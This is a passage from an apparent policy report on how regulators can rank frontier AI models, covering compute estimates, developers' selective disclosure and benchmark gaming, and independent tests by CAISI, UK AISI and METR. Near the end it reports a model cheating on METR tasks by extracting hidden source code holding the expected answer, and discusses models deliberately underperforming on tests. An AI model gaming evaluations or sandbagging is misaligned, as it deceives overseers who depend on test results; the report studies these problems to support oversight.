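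| Assumption about the Opus 4 series | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number precision | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Computing power, in H100s | about 50,000 | about 25,000 |

The old figures give 6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. Nesov did not give a new total, but the new figures give 6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, about a quarter of the old one. The hardware figures agree with this ratio, since half as many chips running at half the speed perform a quarter of the operations.

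A fourfold error is not unusual for a closed model and would fit easily within Epoch AI's "likely" grade. But a revision of that size moved the estimate for the Opus 4 series from three times the American threshold to below it. The revised inputs are guesses too, and Nesov chose them partly to fit Anthropic's statement. Outside estimates like these can give a regulator a reason to ask a developer for its records, but they are too uncertain to show that the developer has broken the law.

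### Who could confirm a count

The developer's own records are the best evidence of training compute. According to Erben and colleagues, an inspector would need logs of chip use for the whole training run, the utilisation achieved, and the chips' peak speed at the precision used. Even these can be misleading, because when two programs share a chip, current tools can't measure how much each one used it.

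In the EU, the AI Office can demand such records. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those whose models have systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be the only people able to report a training run that the company never declared. A provider that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). They could not examine the logs of every model above 10^25, so they will have to rely mostly on what providers tell them.

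Cloud companies already keep billing records of how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and they have less reason than the developer to understate these figures. The records would give an upper limit on training compute but not the exact amount, because they don't separate the final training run from experiments, evaluations and ordinary use, most of which the EU excludes. The AI Act, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require cloud companies to report their customers' training runs.

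An auditor could compare the logs with the electricity and cloud bills and repeat both calculations. The signatories of the White House accord are about to hire auditors, but no published account of it mentions compute counts. A company is free to ask its auditor to check them.

Researchers have also proposed chips that would keep a tamper-proof record of their own use, or save samples of a training run so that an inspector could repeat parts of it. No regulator uses either kind of chip to check compute today. If the chips worked, they would reduce the need to trust the developer's logs, but someone would first have to install them in most of the world's large data centres.

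Training compute is easier to count or estimate for a run that the developer has declared than for an undeclared one. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, and at 40 percent utilisation and 16-bit speed such a cluster needs almost five months to reach 10^25 FLOP. xAI's cluster in Memphis had 100,000 H100s by July 2024 and could reach that total in about three days. An inspector would learn very little from knowing only that the Memphis cluster was busy, and would need to see what each job was for.

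## What developers disclose and what they leave out

Outsiders could calculate DeepSeek-V3's training compute because DeepSeek published its parameter count, training tokens and chip hours. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have withheld such figures for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). All three publish test scores, but each chooses the tests and the harness, and sometimes tests a version of the model that customers can't use.

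### Surveys of what developers publish

The most detailed survey is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 23 companies to report on their main models. Seven did, half as many as the year before. The researchers compiled reports on six more companies from public documents. Two researchers then independently scored each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, agreeing on 89 percent of the answers and settling the rest by discussion. Companies could contest their scores, and these challenges raised the average by almost 10 points.

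The final average was 40.7 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. The drop exaggerates the change in disclosure, because only nine of the questions stayed the same and the researchers made several others stricter. But some companies stopped disclosing some information. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, reported its training compute as 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

| What the company discloses about its main model | Companies, out of 13 |
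|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| Overlap between the training data and the test questions | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Compute used in the final training run | 2 |

A model trained on the test questions can reproduce memorized answers. Unless the developer discloses how many of the test questions were in the training data, an outsider can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

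The two companies that disclosed their compute were IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses. Neither is a frontier developer. IBM put the cost of its final pretraining run at $2 million, which would buy about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used. Wan and colleagues note that developers are most secretive about the models that probably used the most compute, which are the ones a compute threshold is meant to identify.

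Later surveys found similar gaps in disclosure. Stanford HAI reports that American developers have not directly disclosed training compute in recent years, so it relies on Epoch AI's estimates. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models from 2025 without their training code. Anthropic's statement of December 2026 disclosed more than most, but it gave only an upper limit and no figure for any individual model.

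For its *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the Future of Life Institute had seven experts grade nine companies. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a B−, and no other company scored above a D+. Companies also earned credit in this category for signing voluntary pledges and supporting regulation, so a high grade doesn't mean that outsiders can rank a company's models. The institute concedes that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume it is true.

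### Late and missing documents

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in spring 2025 without a model card, its equivalent of a system card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that Google had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". Google still had not published it a week later. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Google considered the release a "Preview" and planned a detailed technical report only once the 2.5 series was generally available. That is a weak reason for waiting, since people can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product.

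OpenAI published the system card for its Deep Research model weeks after the release. Meta never issued a technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. Without these documents, a regulator who wants to compare a new model with a reference model has only the scores in the launch announcement.

Some gaps remain even where the law requires disclosure. The EU requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. When enforcement began in August 2026, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for the larger GPT-5.6 Sol. The lab did not know why, but noted that OpenAI might not need a second summary if it had built Sol from Luna.

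### How selective reporting shifts a comparison

Suppose Heron 2 and Atlas 4, the imaginary models from earlier sections, are equally capable, and Heron wants its model to look better. The simplest way is to choose which benchmark results to publish. If Heron runs 20 benchmarks, Heron 2 will probably win about ten. Heron can publish only eight of those wins, and readers will see Heron 2 ahead on every benchmark.

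Heron can also give its own model more attempts. If both models solve any given problem 40 percent of the time, but Heron 2 gets four attempts and needs only one to succeed, it scores about 87 percent (1 − 0.6^4), while Atlas 4, with one attempt, scores 40 percent. The real gain is usually smaller, because a model fails some problems however often it tries. Better tools have a similar effect, as does spending more time on prompts. Heron's engineers may spend weeks improving the prompts for Heron 2 and an afternoon on those for Atlas 4.

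Heron may copy the score that Atlas 4's developer published at launch rather than run its own test. If Atlas 4 scored 64 percent at launch but scores 70 percent after an update, Heron 2's score of 71 percent looks like a 7-point lead when the real lead is 1 point.

The model that Heron tests may also differ from the one it sells, for example because the test version thinks for longer. In safety testing, the usual problem is that a developer may test an early snapshot and then continue training. In the November 2025 edition of its review of dangerous-capability tests, the Future of Life Institute credits one developer with running the final round of tests on the version it released.

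Finally, Heron can leave out results on dangerous capabilities. AI News reports that in Stanford's 2026 table of benchmarks, developers of frontier models consistently gave capability scores but left most safety and fairness entries empty. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the safety and fairness benchmarks. Only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which measures how well a model resists attempts to get harmful answers from it, so the table has no rival's score to compare it with. xAI publishes no results on how well its models can do AI research, according to the Future of Life Institute. Under the EU's "similarly safe or safer" clause, a general score can't replace a missing result of this kind.

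### Llama 4 and the 27 private variants

On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that statisticians also use to rank sports teams. On Arena's scale, model A beats model B with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S_B − S_A) / 400))

where S_A and S_B are the two scores. Models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model that is 100 points ahead wins about 64 percent of the time.

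In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on a popular AI leaderboard. Users were puzzled because they did not find it better than lower-ranked models. Meta had apparently entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that differed from the one it released to the public, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a news article reposted on The Mail Archive.

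Later that month Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site shortly before the release. Meta's total was 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10 private variants, and no academic laboratory had any. To find models that developers had entered under false names, the researchers collected some 5,800 contests from the site between January and March. They combined these with records of about 2 million votes on 243 models. Eight of the 13 authors, including Hooker, the critic of compute thresholds, worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

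Private testing raises scores even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, because a different set of users would have voted a little differently. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of N equally good variants will on average score this far above their true level:

| Variants tested | Expected gain from luck |
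|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5σ |
| 27 | 2.0σ |
| 50 | 2.2σ |

To see how much luck matters, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If these are the usual 95 percent intervals, the standard error (σ) is about 10 points, and the best of 27 such copies would gain about 20 points by luck. A model with a 20-point lead over another would win only 53 percent of their contests, but 20 points can move a model up several places.

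The study also simulated the effect. A summary box gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from 20. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because adding variants can't lower the expected maximum score. LMArena, which operates Arena, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

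LMArena is right about the simulation, and the true gain from luck is probably closer to its figure than to 100 points. Its reply about the identical copies is less convincing. Their margins of error do overlap, as LMArena notes, so the difference between their scores is within the expected noise. But a developer that picks the highest of many scores tends to pick one that noise has raised.

LMArena also points out that the advantage fades as new users vote. It promised that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes came in. If LMArena pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce an 11-point advantage to about 11 × 3,000 / 5,000 = 6.6 points. Counting only the fresh votes would remove the advantage completely.

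In an earlier reply, quoted by Willison, Arena stressed that it publishes a score only for the model the developer releases. This doesn't prevent selection, since the developer can look at all 27 scores before deciding what to release. Maverick's published score apparently didn't even come from the released model.

Real variants also differ in quality. Singh and colleagues entered two candidates for the final version of a larger Cohere model, and the candidates scored 1097 and 1059. Choosing the better one is ordinary product development, as long as the developer then releases it to the public. In a statement on X, quoted by The Decoder, LMArena argued that if testing helps developers satisfy millions of users, "that's a positive thing". But users' preferences are only loosely related to the dangerous abilities that concern a regulator. A friendlier version of Maverick could rank higher on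 the leaderboard without being any better at hacking.

The two sides also disagree about who could test privately. The study describes an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena replies that it published the policy in March 2024, that any developer may use it, and that Cohere itself tested nine unreleased models in early 2025.

Singh and colleagues propose that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of dropped variants, and limit each developer to perhaps three private variants at a time. Publishing every score would be the more useful change, because anyone could then average all 27 scores of equally good variants, which would reduce the random error to σ / √27, or about 2 points.

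Arena is also poorly suited to maintaining a reference model. The study found that the site had quietly stopped, or nearly stopped, showing 205 of the 243 models to users. A model that gets no new votes is not compared with newer models, so its score depends on old comparisons with models that may also have been removed.

### o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3, about four months before releasing it. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that every model then available scored below 2 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI. He said o3 could score over 25 percent "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing for each answer.

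Epoch AI tested the released o3 and published its result, a score of about 10 percent, on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* explains that OpenAI's December figure was probably an upper bound, from a version that used more computing power. It adds that OpenAI had not necessarily lied, because its December results also included a lower score. OpenAI attributed the difference to tuning the released model for speed (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"*).

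These explanations are believable, and neither requires OpenAI to have cheated. But Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 of the problems, and could see the questions and solutions except for a set that Epoch AI held back. Outsiders therefore had to trust OpenAI not to train on most of the questions. Epoch AI also conceded that it had not been clear enough about its arrangement with OpenAI.

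The lower score did not change o3's rank, since 10 percent was still five times the best score Chen had given for its rivals. But it would have mattered under a rule with a fixed threshold: a duty that applied to any model scoring above 20 percent would have covered the December version but not the April version.

Which score a regulator should use depends on the purpose of the rule. The 10 percent figure is a better guide to what an ordinary customer can do with the model. If the regulator is worried about a government or criminal group that steals the weights and can afford a lot of computing, it should want a test more like the December one.

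### Reasons to overstate and reasons to understate

Both cases made a model look better than the one the public received, which helps with marketing. Wan and colleagues point out that capability scores help a company sell its product, while published risk results could expose it to lawsuits. This may be why 12 of the 13 companies they studied published capability results but only four published risk results at release.

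A rule that adds duties above a certain score gives developers a reason to report low scores. A developer can lower its model's score by using a weak harness, allowing only one attempt and limiting how long the model thinks. If it runs 27 tests and submits the worst result, luck alone will put the score about two standard deviations too low. Under a relative rule, such as the EU's comparison with "the most advanced" models, the developer also benefits if its rivals' models look stronger than they are.

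A company could show customers a score of 25 percent and send a regulator a score of 10 percent, and both could be accurate. The known cases are of overstatement, but this is not reassuring, because hardly any legal duty depended on a benchmark score in early 2025. Now a provider can use low scores to argue that its model should be exempt from the EU's extra duties, and a very high hacking score may lead to an export order like the one against Anthropic.

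Regulators could require a developer that submits a low score to include the highest score it has given customers or investors for the same model on the same benchmark, and to explain any difference. This would not help with a test whose results the developer never advertises, and few companies advertise how well their models can help design a weapon.

### Models that stay inside the company

The public could not test o3 for about four months after its December announcement, but knew it existed. Outsiders cannot rank an internal model that its developer has never mentioned, even if hundreds of employees use it every day.

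Undisclosed internal models are a problem for any rule that refers to the most advanced models. A rule that compares a new system only with models on the market may underestimate the frontier, but nobody outside the companies can apply a rule that includes internal models. The Future of Life Institute's survey asks companies about internal use, but only five of the nine companies responded in 2026. The institute also recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before, rather than after, many employees have access to a model.

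Spending figures give a rough idea of how much work the public doesn't see. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth went into the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, machine-written training data and other research. Much of that spending produced nothing worth ranking, but the total doesn't show what share.

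### Reasons for withholding, and what a regulator could see

Competition is the most common explanation for secrecy about training. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies see their investment in compute as an advantage over rivals, and that copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their data. The companies that declined to take part had other reasons. One said it was not an AI developer, one thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, and one was too busy.

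Developers also cite security, which is a good reason to keep some details of a company's defences secret, but not all of them. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models' weights. These included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason not to answer other questions. Security is an even weaker reason to withhold total training compute, which would be of little use to a thief.

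The risk of misuse is a stronger reason for leaving out details. A full report on a biology test might contain the prompts that got the most dangerous answers. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test for later models.

Most of these objections are to publication, so a developer could still give the facts to a regulator in confidence. A reasonable division might look like this:

| Subject | Suitable for the public | For a regulator in confidence |
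|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The total, rounded | Parameters, tokens and chip logs |
| Capability tests | The version, harness, number of attempts and number of variants tested | Every result, including those of dropped variants |
| Dangerous capabilities | Which risks the developer tested and the overall findings | Questions, prompts and full answers |
| Internal models | Whether any is clearly stronger than the best released model | Its scores, its training compute and who uses it |

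Companies would probably object most to the public entry on internal models, because rivals could learn from it that a stronger product may be coming. But OpenAI disclosed the same information about o3 when it suited its marketing.

Only the regulator can catch a mistake in a confidential report, and the EU's AI Office has few people to look for one. By contrast, anyone could read about o3's two scores. A regulator with reports from several developers can at least compare them, which no single developer can do. But if Heron allowed four attempts and its rival allowed one, the regulator would still have to run the tests again, or find someone who could.

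## Independent tests that run models side by side

Several organisations already run such tests. The main government testers are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Outside government, the nonprofit METR measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, while Epoch AI and the company Artificial Analysis compare models on many benchmarks. Each tester runs all the models itself, so it can hold constant the settings that developers vary when they report their own scores.

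### What a fair comparison requires

All the models need the same tasks, tools and budget. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), every model worked in a simple standard harness and could use up to 1 million tokens on each hacking puzzle. CAISI counted the tokens a model wrote at full value and discounted the tokens it read, which are cheaper to process.

Two models can cost very different amounts to run on the same number of tokens. One of UK AISI's tests, a simulated attack on a company network, allows 100 million tokens per attempt. According to its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 71 with DeepSeek. A regulator worried about misuse should want to see models compared at equal cost as well as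 at equal tokens.

Chance also affects the scores. If a model solves 40 percent of 285 tasks, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 285), or about 2.9 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is 2.9 × √2, or about 4.1 points, so a gap of less than about 8 points could easily be luck. Comparing the models task by task reduces the uncertainty, because a task that is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. Repeated runs also help, since a model may solve a task once and fail it the next time.

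Some of the questions should be secret, in case a model has trained on the answers. CAISI built a benchmark called PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and has never published the tasks. But this secrecy also keeps outsiders from checking whether the tasks are sound.

Finally, the tester has to try hard to get the best performance out of each model. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt recommended by Z.ai, GLM-5.2's developer, and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. It also tested American models with their outer safety filters switched off, so that refusals wouldn't be mistaken for a lack of skill. UK AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort of this kind for open-weight models and probably underestimated them slightly.

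### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

In September 2025, CAISI used 19 benchmarks to compare three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model, V3.1, on almost all the benchmarks. The gap was largest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20 percent more tasks.

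Two months later CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It was only a modest improvement on V3.1, and its rank depended heavily on the field. It scored 84 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 67 for Opus 4, but 56 percent on a software benchmark, against 67 for Opus 4. Rankings also differed between the two benchmarks CAISI used to measure hacking. On Cybench, gpt-oss led Kimi K2 by 49.5 percent to 40.0, but on CVE-Bench Kimi K2 led by 50.5 to 42.2. Under a rule that referred only to "a hacking benchmark", either model could have ranked higher.

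CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026, about 8 months behind the American frontier. These are its scores in percent, next to those of two American models:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| PortBench (software, secret) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, partly secret) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
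| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99 | 94 | 96 |

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that the large gap in CAISI's results comes from the first three benchmarks. The table supports this, since DeepSeek V4 trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on those three but averages 87.8 percent on the other six, compared with 87.2 for Opus. They add that CAISI ran only part of the hacking benchmark on DeepSeek and estimated the rest, and that it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

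CAISI had already addressed some of this in its original report. It chose the benchmarks before it saw any results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published GPQA score to rule out errors in its set-up. The unusual scoring of ARC-AGI-2 applied to every model, so it probably didn't change their order. The three disputed benchmarks also leave the most room for the models to differ, since all three models score above 90 percent in mathematics. Of these benchmarks, PortBench is the strongest because no developer could have trained on it, and the estimated hacking score is the weakest.

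Brand and Lambert's other objection, that skilled users don't choose a harness as simple as CAISI's, is harder to answer. Developers train their models to work in richer harnesses such as Claude Code, and Brand and Lambert would test each model in the harness that suits it best, with prompts written for that model. This would better show what a model can do in practice, but the results would also depend on the quality of the tools. A tester with enough time could run both versions and report whether the models' ranking changes. Brand and Lambert disagree about the likely result. Brand thinks open models are close to closed ones, while Lambert thinks the gap is larger.

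CAISI's neutrality is also open to question. When it published the 2025 comparison, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". His department both promotes American AI and decides which models need export licences. But CAISI's later findings were less favourable to American companies. In July 2026 it judged that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released in June, was similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025 and similar in hacking to Opus 4.6 from February. Z.ai had rated its model higher, placing its coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent.

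UK AISI and CAISI published the newest of these comparisons, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The most serious result is running code of the model's choice on the target. Kimi K3 did not achieve this in any of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. In the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

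CAISI's own report from the same month gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9, rather than 24. Neither document explains the difference. Although small, it is a reason to compare models only within a single set of results, even when the tester and benchmark are the same.

### How far behind, in months

CAISI and UK AISI often express a model's rank as a lag. They look for the earlier frontier model that it most resembles and count the months between the two releases. The result depends on who chose the tests and what they measured, as DeepSeek V4 Pro shows:

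| Source of the comparison | What it measured | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Benchmarks of its own choice | About 2 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short hacking tasks | About 5 months |
| UK AISI | A simulated network attack | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |

A lag is easy to understand and avoids the problem that 5 points on one benchmark may be a bigger difference than 5 on another. News reports often give a percentage instead. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap between Chinese and American models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at about 3 percent by October. A percentage gap shrinks as all models approach full marks on a test,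 even if the stronger model is still far ahead on harder problems.

But a lag in months doesn't measure the gap in capability either. If the frontier stands still for half a year and a model stays equally far below it, the lag grows by six months while the gap stays the same. The lag is also a poor guide to when a model will catch up. In July 2026, UK AISI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It warned that this did not predict when one would match the large jump made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. Kimi K3 came out three months after that jump and was still well short of it.

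When a test reports how far a model lags behind the frontier, the most useful detail for a legal rule is the name of the model it matches. Another laboratory can test whether a model is "similar to Opus 4.6 in hacking", but the meaning of "five months behind" changes depending on which model is chosen as the frontier.

### METR's time horizon

METR ranks models by the length of the tasks they can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the model should succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes. A two-hour horizon refers to the expert's time, and the model usually finishes much faster.

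METR first pays professionals to do most of the tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if two people need 1 hour and 4 hours, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours long. For some tasks it has only an estimate. It then chooses a suitable harness for the model on a small practice set, runs the model six times on each of the real tasks and fits a curve to the results. The curve can be written as

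P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If Heron 2, the imaginary model, had a horizon of 4 hours and b were 1, it would succeed at 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 25 percent of twelve-hour tasks.

The real pattern is less smooth. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeds at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always fails at about a third, and gets mixed results on the rest.

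METR's critics mostly question its estimates of how long tasks take people. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls the tasks contrived and the sample of people small and biased towards METR's peers. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 28 hours. Counting the people who failed a task would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

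Such errors are a serious problem for a fixed threshold, like a rule covering every model with a horizon above 8 hours. They matter less for ranking, because if the human times are all too long, every model's horizon is too long. The distances between models are less reliable than their order. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for the models as 30-minute tasks. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

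### When a model outgrows the test

By early 2026 the best models could do most of METR's tasks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR then tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of about 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

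The intervals are so wide because METR has few tasks that long, so the point where the curve falls to 50 percent depends on a handful of results. If b is 1, a model that succeeds at 70 percent of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of about 19 hours, while one that succeeds at 80 percent has a horizon of 32 hours. With ten such tasks, one extra success makes that difference.

The interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon contains the interval for Mythos Preview's, so the time horizon can't show which model is more capable. CAISI's tests show a clear difference between them. Mythos Preview scored 80 percent on PortBench and Opus 4.6 scored 60 percent, though the scores come from different reports. A regulator needs a test that is hard enough for both models, and has to replace it when models improve.

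METR had a different problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness (METR, 2026). In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its horizon therefore depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating. Counting cheating as failure seems right if the question is whether the model can do the task as set, but a regulator worried about hacking might see it as evidence of skill.

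In November METR published harder tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that METR added much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. That result helps show what models can't yet do, but a test can't rank models if they all fail it or all pass it.

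Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Epoch AI also publishes results by field. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's overall capability index but lower in software engineering.

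Artificial Analysis updates its comparisons frequently. Its Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations of economically useful tasks. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that an update raised DeepSeek's small V4 Flash from 40 points to 50. This put it ahead of the larger V4 Pro, which scored 44, so a ranking based on an April test of V4 Flash would have been wrong by August.

### Access, independence and timing

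CAISI could run GLM-5.2 on its own servers because the weights are public. Testers of closed models need the developer's help to get access that ordinary customers don't have, such as the versions without outer filters that CAISI and UK AISI used. Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI mostly test what customers can buy, with the filters in place.

METR sometimes gets deeper access, on terms that limit its independence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it received a version without some safeguards and could read the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published text. In September, METR (2026) had ten business days to test Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR also stated that it did not aim to verify whether the model met any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so a regulator could not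 simply adopt the result as a ruling.

The terms were stricter for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's explanation that the details could help competitors is believable, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment, much as they would otherwise have to trust Anthropic's. A government tester with a legal right to the evidence could at least show it to a court in private.

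No amount of access fully solves the problem if a model recognises a test and deliberately performs below its ability. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal this, because the model might do the same each time. Reading the model's reasoning may help if it writes down what it is doing.

Results also tend to arrive late. CAISI finished its tests 22 days after GLM-5.2 was released and published the results nine days later (CAISI, 2026). By then anyone could have downloaded the weights, and it was too late for a duty to test before release to have any effect. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a normal time-horizon measurement and skips some models. In May 2026 it had not published a time horizon for Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. These delays matter less for duties that continue after release, such as reporting incidents.

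### Which findings would hold up

Before a regulator can find that model A is at least as capable as model B in some field, it has to decide how large a shortfall to ignore. Suppose it allows 5 points and wants to know whether GLM-5.2 is at least as good as DeepSeek V4 Pro at software engineering. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 trails by 2.1 points. CAISI's standard errors of 4.5 and 5.4 give a standard error of √(4.5² + 5.4²) ≈ 7.0 for the difference, so the 95 percent interval runs from about 16 points behind to 12 points ahead. The two models look equal, but the test is too imprecise to show that GLM-5.2 trails by no more than 5 points.

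Other comparisons are clearer:

| Possible finding | Evidence | Would it hold up? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is at least as capable as Opus 4.8 in hacking | CAISI: 57 against 38 percent on ExploitBench and 66 against 48 on CTF-Archive-Diamond | Yes |
| Kimi K3 is at least as capable as GLM-5.2 in hacking | UK AISI and CAISI: ahead on ExploitBench and in the network attack | Yes, though the results are preliminary |
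| GLM-5.2 is at least as capable as Opus 4.6 in hacking | UK AISI: similar on short tasks, but GLM-5.2 stalls earlier in the network attack | Only for short tasks |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro is at least as capable as Opus 4.6 overall | Ahead on four of CAISI's nine benchmarks, far behind on three | No |
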